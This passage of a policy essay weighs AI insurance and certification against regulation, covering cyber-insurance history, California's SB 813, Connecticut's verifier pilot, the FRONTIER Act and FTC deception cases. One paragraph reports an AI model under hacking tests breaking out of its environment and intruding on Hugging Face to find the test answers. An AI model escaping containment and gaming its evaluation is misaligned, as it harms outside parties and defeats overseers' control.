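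The founders also say that this work contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. The figure is correct. The Centers for Disease Control counted 18 deaths per 100 million miles in 1925 and 1.7 in 1997. But the rate had already fallen roughly 70%, to about 5, by 1959, when the IIHS was founded. It then fell by another two-thirds, in a period that also brought federal standards, seat belt laws, a crackdown on drunk driving and better emergency medicine. Insurers surely contributed, but the 90% figure doesn't show how much.

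### Three Mile Island

AIUC's essay wrongly says that private insurance fully covered the cleanup after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The cleanup cost almost $1 billion and lasted until 1993. The plant's property insurance paid its limit of $300 million. The rest came from the plant's owner and its customers, other utilities, the federal government and the states of Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

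The mistake may come from confusing two kinds of insurance. The plant's liability insurers did cover what it owed to the public, about $71 million including legal costs, without exhausting their limit. But the liability scheme exists because of a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to CSIS, private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power on their own at a price the utilities could pay. A federal agency also licenses and inspects every reactor, so nuclear insurance operates within one of the most heavily regulated industries in the country.

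*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a more useful precedent. Injury rates among American workers halved between 1926 and 1945, as insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. The states had already made employers liable for workplace injuries and required them to insure. The inspectors deserve some of the credit, but those laws gave insurers the reason to send them. Electrical and fire safety standards are the only one of these examples in which insurers were well ahead of the law.

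### The experience of cyber insurance

Governments have already tried relying on insurers to make a digital technology safer. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe the hope at the time that insurers would learn from claims which protections worked, reward customers who installed them, and update policies every year, while government took far longer to pass a single rule. AIUC's founders now say almost the same about AI.

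The cyber insurance market grew, but insurers mostly did not reward good security, partly because they had poor data. Companies hid many attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods, so past claims were a weak guide to future ones. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

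Insurers also relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Because the answers were unreliable, most insurers based premiums on revenue and industry, so better security rarely lowered a company's premium.

Insurers learned less than they should have even from their own claims files. Lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, because a plaintiff might later use the record in court. This protected the policyholder from lawsuits and the insurer from claims, but did nothing to prevent further attacks. Trout, who defends insurance as a way of governing AI, agrees that this happened and sees new law as the only real remedy.

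One of the promoters' replies is that cyber insurance did eventually raise standards. According to Trout, insurers now agree on requiring a few protections, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication an industry mainstay. This is an achievement, although insurers often couldn't tell whether a customer had set it up properly.

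Another reply is that AI is easier to test. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that up to 25% of certain attacks succeed in AIUC's first round of tests, and that the rate often falls by 90% once the vendor adds safeguards. That would reduce a 25% rate to 2.5%, a larger improvement than a questionnaire could be expected to produce. The figures come from AIUC and describe some of the worst cases, so they are weak evidence about a typical vendor. They also support testing more than insurance, since a law requiring the same tests could lead to the same repairs.

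Insurance would help if it persuaded vendors to take tests they would otherwise skip. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt it will, because brokers and customers press insurers to keep their checks light. Kvist has confirmed that AIUC's certification costs five to six figures. A rival insurer that asked only for a two-page form could attract any vendor whose customers don't ask for the certificate.

CSIS accepts most of the sceptics' account of the history but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It argues that cyber insurance lacked verification, shared incident data and standards that anyone could audit, and that governments should help build all three for AI. In particular, it wants states to license the independent verification organisations that Fathom devised. Fathom paid for the CSIS report, which is a reason to treat that recommendation with some care. The plan relies on government to make insurance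 work, so it does not support replacing regulation with insurance.

The sceptics concede that regulators don't know which AI safeguards work best either. A regulator's main advantage is that it can order every company, insured or not, to report its failures. Schwarcz and Wolff regret that the US didn't pass a law requiring critical industries to report cyberattacks until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting.

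They also expect insurers to do well with some kinds of AI. Self-driving car crashes are visible and could become frequent enough to provide good data. A chatbot's mistake about a refund rule is harder to track, because the customer may never notice it and the company has no reason to announce it.

### Which harms does an insurer have reason to prevent?

Even an insurer with perfect information cares only about losses it might have to pay. Suppose a vendor's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of failing and causing $100 million of harm. A safeguard costing $200,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%, preventing $1 million of expected harm a year. The table shows how much the safeguard would save the insurer.

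| What the insurer covers | Payout after a failure | Insurer's expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| All the harm | $100 million | $1 million |
| Only the $30 million for which the vendor is legally liable | $30 million | $300,000 |
| The same, with a $10 million limit | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Nothing, because of an exclusion | $0 | $0 |

The saving is the most the insurer could take off the premium in return for the safeguard. That discount could cover the safeguard's cost in the first two cases but not in the last two, although the safeguard would prevent the same amount of harm in each. A regulator could require the safeguard in all four cases.

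Harm often falls on people who have no contract with the company responsible. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had spent most of four days inside its systems. According to CSIS, OpenAI then acknowledged that the intruder was one of its models. OpenAI had been testing the model's hacking ability with its safety guardrails off, and the model broke out to look for the test answers. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the incident and $100 million in computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. Hugging Face might be able to sue, but until someone establishes what OpenAI owes for an accident like this, an insurer can't know how much it is worth spending to prevent another.

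AIUC's standard shows how weak the demand for protecting outsiders can be. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that the most disputed requirements concerned harm to society, such as whether an agent could help someone carry out large cyberattacks, because few businesses buying agents worry about this. AIUC included them anyway, partly because one disaster could put people off the whole industry. That was responsible, but it depended on AIUC's judgement rather than customer demand. Asked when testers should stop looking for flaws, Kvist said the market ultimately decides, through how much assurance people will pay for.

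Insurers also have reason to avoid some of the largest risks. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. A failure at one of them could cause losses for many policyholders at once, and the report advises insurers to exclude such losses for now. This exclusion is prudent for a small insurer, but it leaves insurers with no direct financial reason to prevent the failures that could spread furthest.

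Model developers have little insurance cover compared with the claims against them. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, while the lawsuits it faces run into billions, according to CSIS. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Because an insurer pays only up to the policy limit, it saves little by reducing a loss that far exceeds that limit.

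Developers also lose their own financial incentive to prevent further harm once the damages are large enough. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no further financial reason to care whether one million or two million people died. The essay recommends punitive damages, which courts impose as punishment on top of compensation.

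Trout gives the best reply on rare disasters. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government study estimated once in every 20,000. The insurers' estimate was much closer to the actual rate. They had little data, but they knew they would have to pay if an incident happened. Trout argues that insurers facing such losses have a strong reason to study the risk, monitor their customers and insist on safeguards.

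This is good evidence that insurers can price rare events when they accept the risk knowingly, but it applies less well to the rarest events. With about a hundred reactors, one incident per 400 reactor-years means one every four years, which is often enough for insurers to check their estimates. Insurers could not check their estimates this way for an AI disaster that happened once in a century, and AI models would change completely in the meantime.

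Promoters propose covering the largest losses with shared or public money. Trout suggests that AI developers form a mutual and insure one another, as nuclear operators do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches about $500 million of private cover per company, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars, with the government covering losses beyond that. Each company would still lose money in a disaster, so it would keep some incentive to take care. But a government that promised to pay for the worst accidents would want to prevent them, and would probably need its own inspectors and rules. A government backstop is therefore more likely to require regulation than to replace it.

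### Can the argument itself be safety-washing?

A claim that insurers have AI under control can make the industry look safer than it is, as a certification badge can with a product. Lawmakers might then leave gaps in the law because they believe insurers have filled them. This can happen without anyone intending it. The officials who promoted cyber insurance in 2012 sincerely thought it would improve security, and the experts who advised them had good reasons to think so.

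At least one official document has already overstated what insurance can do. In 2025 a working group on the most advanced AI models drafted a policy report for California. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the draft, published as *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), welcomed its interest in insurance but objected to its suggestion that insurance without liability would make companies pay for the harm they cause. A company that owes its victims nothing has no liability to insure, which is easy to forget when people present insurance as an alternative to law.

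In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. The withdrawal also removed a reason for companies to buy insurance, so insurers are less likely to make up for weaker regulation in Europe.

The insurance industry has made a version of the founders' argument to the US Congress. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that underwriting standards "often act as a form of guardrails" and that companies adopt AI faster when they govern it well. Neither statement was a request for Congress not to regulate, and Kalinich later co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which contains a long list of requests to government.

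There is little sign that AIUC has used the argument to oppose a safety law. Its published requests mostly favor such laws, and Kvist told Cosmos Institute that the credit rating agencies of 2008 show how private companies can fail at governance. The greater risk is that other people will repeat the slogan that Franklin beat fires without regulation, and that legislators will read it without learning about mandates, backstops or the harms that insurers exclude.

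For now, insurers are restricting AI mainly by refusing to cover it. More than 60 insurance groups had filed to use AI exclusions by the summer of 2026, which CSIS calls regulation "by withdrawal". An exclusion may discourage a cautious company from using AI at all, but it gives a company that goes ahead no guidance on how to do so safely. CSIS also raises the democratic objection that insurers answer to their investors and need not weigh the public interest. It responds that Congress often fails to act or acts too late, so the realistic alternative to private rules may be no rules.

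That response is fair, but it supports insurance as a supplement while the law catches up. Even the AI Frontiers proposal, which favors insurers over hired verifiers as judges of AI safety, depends on a law requiring developers to buy insurance. The two sides largely agree on incident reporting. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require companies to report AI failures, and AIUC's report calls for mandatory disclosure of severe ones. Insurers could use the same reports to set their prices.

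## What does the law grant for a certificate, and when does it punish a false claim?

In 2025 California legislators considered a bill that would have protected companies from most lawsuits over injuries their AI caused, if the AI had a certificate. The bill became law in September 2026 without that protection. Connecticut had already given certificates a limited role in court that spring, and a bill in Congress would make the largest AI developers hire verifiers. The rules against false claims about certificates and insurance are much older. Regulators developed them for websites and financial firms, but most also apply to AI products.

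### How California's shield disappeared

Under the original version of state senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, safety standards would be voluntary, but companies that met them and got certified would be eligible for legal protection, according to his office. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), describes the March 2025 version of the bill, under which the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence to a lawsuit, except in cases of intentional misconduct. It would have protected both the developer and the businesses that used the system.

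The committee gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee also thinks the bill would discourage companies from looking for problems, because a company that knew of a danger might lose the defence.

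A customer like Jake Moffatt could still have sued, because the defence did not cover purely financial losses. The defence therefore mattered more for products such as cars and medical tools than for a refund chatbot.

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. A plaintiff could rebut it with evidence. This was a big concession, because plaintiffs in negligence cases normally have to prove carelessness anyway.

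The presumption later disappeared too, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The final law makes an audit that follows a standard identified under it "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. This probably gives companies little they didn't already have. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill, had pointed out that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards.

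Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, along with AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AI Frontiers describes SB 813 as having failed, but only the shield failed.

### What SB 813 does instead

The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO will be an auditor that the agency has recognised as an expert in assessing the risks of AI systems, and no company has to hire one.

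The agency must publish a prominent notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. This is a useful precaution against safety-washing, because customers could easily mistake an assessment by a "state-designated" verifier for state approval. However, the notice will be on the agency's website, and customers are more likely to read the vendor's site.

Legislators also changed what a "covered AI audit" assesses. In an earlier version, it assessed whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final law, it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A vendor could therefore pass without anyone counting how often its agent makes mistakes, although the agency must consider whether an IVO can assess the risks of AI systems in operation.

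The company under assessment may choose and pay its own verifier. It must pay "reasonable market rates", and the fee cannot depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing, but a verifier may still be lenient in the hope of repeat business. Market rates can also be too low to pay for proper work, as they were for the factory audits in Gujarat.

The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must take account of conflicts of interest, poor records and material misrepresentations in audit reports. Each IVO must also report every year on its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence. These reports could help outsiders spot an IVO that depends on one or two large clients.

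BSA, a software industry group, warned instead that SB 813 could lead California away from international AI standards, though it welcomed the instruction to align the state's criteria with existing ones where practicable. If the agency follows that instruction closely, companies may be able to reuse some of the work they did for ISO/IEC 42001. That would save money but carry over the limits of an audit that examines an organisation instead of testing its products.

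### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's scheme gives a certificate a clearer legal effect, but only in certain lawsuits. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), the pilot checks whether AI models follow best practices for preventing harm, and it replaced one meant to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy.

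Each applicant proposes the risks it will check, the level of each risk it considers acceptable, and how it will measure them. This lets the state compare several approaches, but two verified models may have met very different requirements. An IVO must reassess a model after a material change to its training data, its intended use or the setting where people use it. Reassessment would help with one of the main weaknesses of existing certificates, that the product can change soon after the test.

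A company can use its verification as evidence if someone sues it for personal injury or property damage. The harm must be of a kind that the state approved the IVO to check for. For example, a certificate that a medical chatbot does not recommend dangerous doses would not help in a case about leaked patient records. A company also cannot use its verification as evidence if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make the corrections the IVO required.

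A company cannot use the certificate as evidence against the attorney general or a state agency. The pilot also does little for the vendor of a refund chatbot, because a customer who overpays for a flight has suffered neither an injury nor property damage.

The law has no specific rule on who pays the IVO. Applicants must describe their own policies for avoiding conflicts of interest, and the department can remove an IVO whose process is ineffective or misleading. It can also remove one if a verified model causes the type of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the failure reflects a serious flaw in its methods.

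The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, after only 15 months. Serious incidents are too rare for the evaluation to show whether verified models are safer, unless hundreds of companies take part. It is more likely to show whether companies want the certificate and whether the IVOs can do the work.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would apply to a few of the largest AI companies and require them to hire a verifier. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Democratic and Republican co-sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, and it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. If it has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

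The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a federally licensed IVO. At least every six months, the IVO would assess whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The remaining risk would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed it.

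The IVO would issue a report instead of a badge. It would have to list any failures it found and send the report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not keep a bad report from the government. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Customers would learn more from these documents than from AI agent vendors' announcements, which omit failures, although the redactions might remove some of the most important details.

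The developer would choose its IVO, which gives the IVO a reason to be lenient. To guard against this, the bill would require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified failed to reach the acceptable level, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. An IVO that suspects a flaw therefore protects itself by reporting it. But the safeguard depends on someone else discovering the flaw, and catastrophic risks may stay hidden for years.

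The bill's verification section protects the IVO from lawsuits but gives no such protection to the developer. After a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, one lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster could bankrupt any verifier, and few firms would take the work. But the protection also means that a negligent IVO could owe the victims nothing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, does not mention this immunity.

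According to the summary, the bill would also stop states from setting their own audit requirements for developers on catastrophic risks. Illinois adopted such a requirement in July 2026, when it was the only state with a law requiring outside audits of AI, according to DLA Piper (2026). SB 813 would probably be unaffected, because it does not require anything of developers.

AI Frontiers reports that Virginia has so far only directed a state commission to study the IVO model, so a certificate under that model has no legal effect there.

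| | Status | Who chooses and pays the verifier | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Law since September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | The company may do both; the fee cannot depend on the result | Relevant but not conclusive |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted; runs from October 2027 to March 2031 | No specific rule | Evidence in private lawsuits over injury or property damage |
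| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee in September 2026 | The developer retains a licensed verifier | No shield for the developer; near-total immunity for the verifier |
| Virginia | Under study | Undecided | None |

### Should a certificate protect its holder from lawsuits?

Proposals for legal immunity may return in other states. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was looking for more state legislators in late 2025 to propose certification schemes that would include some immunity for companies.

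Supporters reasonably argue that a voluntary scheme needs a reward. Negligence law requires a developer to take reasonable care, but the developer may not learn what that means until a court decides after an accident. A certifier can set out the precautions in advance and update them as the technology changes. The academics and other experts who supported SB 813 told the Senate committee that legal clarity would encourage people to adopt AI and companies to follow the best available safety practices.

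The original bill also required certified developers to exercise "heightened care", a stricter standard than negligence law sets. If certifiers had applied that standard properly, few careless developers would have had a certificate to protect them.

The objection is that some certifiers will not apply it properly. The committee warned of a race to the bottom, in which certifiers lower their standards to compete for clients. A legal shield makes this race more likely because it is worth most to the companies most likely to lose a lawsuit.

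Suppose a certificate brings any developer $500,000 a year in extra profit from sales. Certification costs a careful developer $100,000 and a careless one $600,000, because the careless one needs more attempts and repairs. Without a liability shield, only the careful developer applies. The careless developer also has a 3% chance each year of negligently causing $10 million of injuries, so it expects to owe $300,000 a year on average. The careful developer is rarely negligent and expects to owe almost nothing.

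| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit from sales | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost of certification | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Gain or loss without a shield | $400,000 gain | $100,000 loss |
| Damages the shield would save | About $0 | $300,000 |
| Gain with a shield | About $400,000 | $200,000 |

With a shield, the careless developer applies too. To keep it out, the certifier would have to make the test strict enough that passing would cost the careless developer more than $800,000, rather than more than $500,000. So a legal shield requires a stricter certificate just when a lenient one would bring certifiers more customers. Supporters could reply that the shield also benefits careful developers, since courts make mistakes and even a successful defence is expensive, but that benefit would not keep the careless developer out.

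A shield also changes who pays for the certifier's mistakes. Normally, people injured by a dangerous product can sue its developer even if a certifier wrongly passed it. With a complete shield, they would bear the $10 million themselves. The developer's liability insurer would pay nothing, so it would have no reason to demand safeguards. Legislators who, like AIUC's founders, want insurers to make AI safer should therefore be wary of giving certified companies immunity.

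The version of SB 813 that passed avoids these problems, but it gives companies less reason to volunteer. Fathom supported it anyway. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that verification gives companies "a credible way to show their system safeguards work as intended." The Senate committee similarly wrote in 2025 that the trust of customers and government purchasers might be enough of a reward.

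### Certificates and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives a "presumption of conformity" to high-risk AI systems that meet certain standards, which means authorities presume that the systems meet the legal requirements those standards cover. Under Article 40, this applies only to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies adopt at the European Commission's request, and only after the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to them.

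Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor AIUC-1 gives this presumption. ISO/IEC 42001 was not written to implement the Act, and it lets an organisation largely decide which risks to accept. The Act requires companies to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, regardless of how much risk the companies are willing to accept. European standards bodies have therefore been drafting a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management system that the Act requires.

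Mindgard likewise writes that AIUC-1 certification does not by itself demonstrate compliance with the Act, although much of the work overlaps. A vendor that has already tested how its agent resists attacks, for example, has done some of that work. But it would be wrong for the vendor to claim that it complies with the EU AI Act because it is AIUC-1 certified.

Many AI agents do not need the presumption, because the Act does not class them as high-risk. An airline's refund chatbot would normally have to make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine, but would not have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

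People can also misunderstand the CE marking, which the Act requires on high-risk systems to indicate that they meet EU requirements. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the company that supplies the system may do the assessment itself, without an outside certifier.

### TRUSTe's missing reviews

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and concerns something that would affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and the definition of safety-washing does not depend on intent either.

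TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, told the public that it reviewed every certified company each year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that after TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008, it continued to certify websites that described it as a nonprofit. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent how or how often it evaluates companies.

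TRUSTe was charged with not following the process it had advertised. The charges did not address Edelman's finding that websites with the seal were more likely than others to be untrustworthy. The case would have been much harder to make if TRUSTe had promised a single review and carried it out badly. Deception law can make a certifier keep its promises without requiring it to promise much.

An AI certifier that advertised quarterly tests and skipped them would be in a similar position to TRUSTe. Its customers could also be at risk. Lovable, for example, tells its users that it is "re-tested every quarter", which would become false if the tests stopped, even if Lovable had not noticed. There is no evidence that AIUC has skipped any tests.

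The FTC has acted against weaker seals as well. In 2010 it accused ControlScan, which sold security and privacy seals to websites, of issuing some seals with little or no checking. The seals displayed the current date, although ControlScan did not check the sites every day. In 2011 the FTC accused Tested Green of selling environmental certificates to anyone who paid, without testing anything. Both cases are useful precedents for AI certificates. ControlScan's date stamp made its checks look more recent than they were, and an AI badge may mislead in the same way if the vendor has changed its model since the last test.

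The penalties are often small. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first deceptive claim under section 5, though it can seek more than $50,000 per violation if the company later breaks an FTC order. Customers cannot sue under section 5, but they may have claims under state law. A competitor that loses sales to a false advertisement can sue under the federal Lanham Act, and a vendor that spent months earning a certificate has good reason to sue a rival that falsely claims one.

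### Unauthorised marks in Europe

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 blacklists displaying a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation. Blacklisted practices are always considered unfair, so the authorities don't have to show that the mark misled anyone.

Another item on the list bans claims that a public or private body has approved a product when it has not, and claims that breach the terms of an approval. A company that put an "ISO 42001 certified" badge on a consumer chatbot might break this rule even if the company's own certificate were genuine, because every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products.

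The blacklist protects only consumers. It would apply to an AI app that people buy for personal use but not to an agent that a vendor sells only to airlines. A separate EU directive prohibits advertising that misleads businesses, but it has no blacklist, so the airline or the authorities would have to show that the advertisement was misleading.

Since September 2026, the consumer rules have been stricter for sustainability labels, marks that promote a product's environmental or social qualities. Companies may use only labels established by a public authority or based on a proper certification scheme. The body that monitors compliance must be independent of both the company and the scheme's owner. An AI safety badge would not normally count as a sustainability label, and no similar rule exists for AI safety labels. If one did, AIUC would have to change its scheme, because it owns the standard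 and runs the technical tests itself.

### When a crypto firm calls itself insured

The closest precedent for a misleading use of the word "insured" comes from cryptocurrency. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US government agency, protects deposits if an insured bank fails, normally up to $250,000 per customer at each bank. It does not protect customers against the failure of a company that keeps their money at such a bank.

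Voyager, a cryptocurrency platform, blurred this difference. It held its customers' dollars at an insured bank and told them that FDIC insurance would also protect them if Voyager itself failed. Voyager filed for bankruptcy in July 2022, and later that month the FDIC and the Federal Reserve demanded that it stop making these claims, which they called false and misleading.

In August 2022 the FDIC sent a similar demand to FTX US, another cryptocurrency company. Its president had written on Twitter that employers' direct deposits to FTX US went into individually FDIC-insured bank accounts in users' names, and that stocks bought through the company were in FDIC-insured accounts. The FDIC does not insure stocks. FTX US filed for bankruptcy that November, along with the rest of the FTX group.

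Voyager's claim was persuasive because it referred to a real insurance scheme. The scheme covered the failure of Voyager's bank, but customers thought it covered the failure of Voyager itself. An AI vendor's customers can similarly mistake the vendor's liability policy for cover of their own.

Federal law already prohibited false claims about deposit insurance, and a rule on how the FDIC would enforce the ban took effect in July 2022. In December 2023 the FDIC adopted a more specific rule. A company that advertises deposit insurance but is not an insured bank must now make clear that it is not one, and that the insurance protects customers only if an insured bank fails. The FTC also sued Voyager under section 5 in October 2023, and Voyager agreed to a permanent ban on handling consumers' assets.

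The FDIC's rule is a good model for disclosure about AI insurance, because it makes companies explain whose failure the insurance covers. The rule does not itself apply to AI insurance. It protects the reputation of a government scheme, whereas AI vendors buy private policies with very different terms.

### Three claims about an AI agent

The easiest case is a vendor that displays the AIUC-1 badge without having earned the certificate, or calls itself insured after its policy has lapsed. The claim is false and likely to affect a customer's choice, so it would be deceptive under section 5. In Europe, displaying an unearned badge to consumers would also break the blacklist's rule on trust marks. The blacklist doesn't name false claims about insurance, but the directive's general ban on misleading statements would cover them.

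The vendor may not know that its claim is false. If the allegations against Delve were true, for example, some of its customers would have advertised security certificates without realising that nobody had done a proper audit. Section 5 does not require intent, although a regulator would probably first pursue the company that sold the certificates.

**A true claim can mislead by omitting its scope.** Suppose an airline's supplier has a certificate only for its baggage agent, but writes "our AI agents are certified" on the page where it sells its refund agent. The page suggests that the refund agent is certified too. Both section 5 and European law prohibit misleading omissions, so this claim would probably be illegal.

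The FTC's Green Guides are guidance on environmental marketing and do not apply to AI safety, but their reasoning is relevant to AI safety certificates. Under the guides, a company that uses a third party's certificate still needs evidence for everything the seal reasonably conveys to customers. The guides also recommend explaining what a seal covers.

The answer is less clear if the vendor advertises only the certified agent and gives the scope in its audit report. A corporate buyer with a security team may read the report before signing, so a regulator would struggle to argue that the badge misled that buyer. A small business that sees only the badge has a better argument that it was misled.

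Suppose a vendor that handles millions of dollars in refunds calls itself "insured", but its policy has a $100,000 limit. Current law is least likely to prohibit a true claim like this one, because the vendor does have insurance and the word doesn't specify an amount. A regulator would have to show that reasonable customers expect more coverage, and the experiments on AI labels have not tested how people understand "insured".

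Whether a vendor's claim to be insured is misleading could depend on the words around it. A statement that customers are "fully covered" would be misleading if the policy could pay only a small part of their losses. So would a promise that insurance will refund wrong answers, if the vendor's retention (the amount it pays before the insurer does) is $500,000 and a typical claim is $800. A vendor that says only "insured" probably faces no legal penalty, even if its customers could still be left with their losses.

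Legislators could close this gap by requiring any vendor that advertises insurance to state who holds the policy, the limit that applies to AI, and whether customers can claim directly. Vendors could easily comply, since all three facts should be in their policies. Customers could then compare insured vendors, which they can rarely do now.

### What regulators have punished so far

The best-known cases about misleading AI marketing concern exaggerated abilities, a practice called AI-washing. The insurer Beazley cites the first such case from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which settled in 2024 with two investment advisers that had misrepresented their use of AI. They paid a combined $400,000 in penalties. Beazley advises company boards to treat claims about AI like financial claims and keep evidence for them.

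In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC alleged that independent testing had found only 53% on general text. The case shows that the FTC will compare a company's statistics with test results. This may give vendors of AI agents one reason to publish the number of tests instead of the pass rate, since the number of tests is hard to disprove.

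Another case, also from 2025, involved a claim closer to certification. accessiBe claimed its AI tool could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. The FTC alleged that this was untrue and that the company had presented paid reviews as independent opinions. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million. A vendor that falsely claimed its agent met a safety standard would face much the same argument.

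None of these three cases involved an AI safety certificate or an insurance policy, so no court used them to decide what "certified" or "insured" implies about an AI agent.

The FRONTIER Act would add much larger penalties, but for a narrower group of statements. A frontier developer that knowingly gave a false impression in a required safety report could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued. Statements made reasonably and in good faith would be exempt. The bill would also forbid IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but its fines for breaking the verification rules apply to developers, so a dishonest IVO would mainly risk losing its licence.
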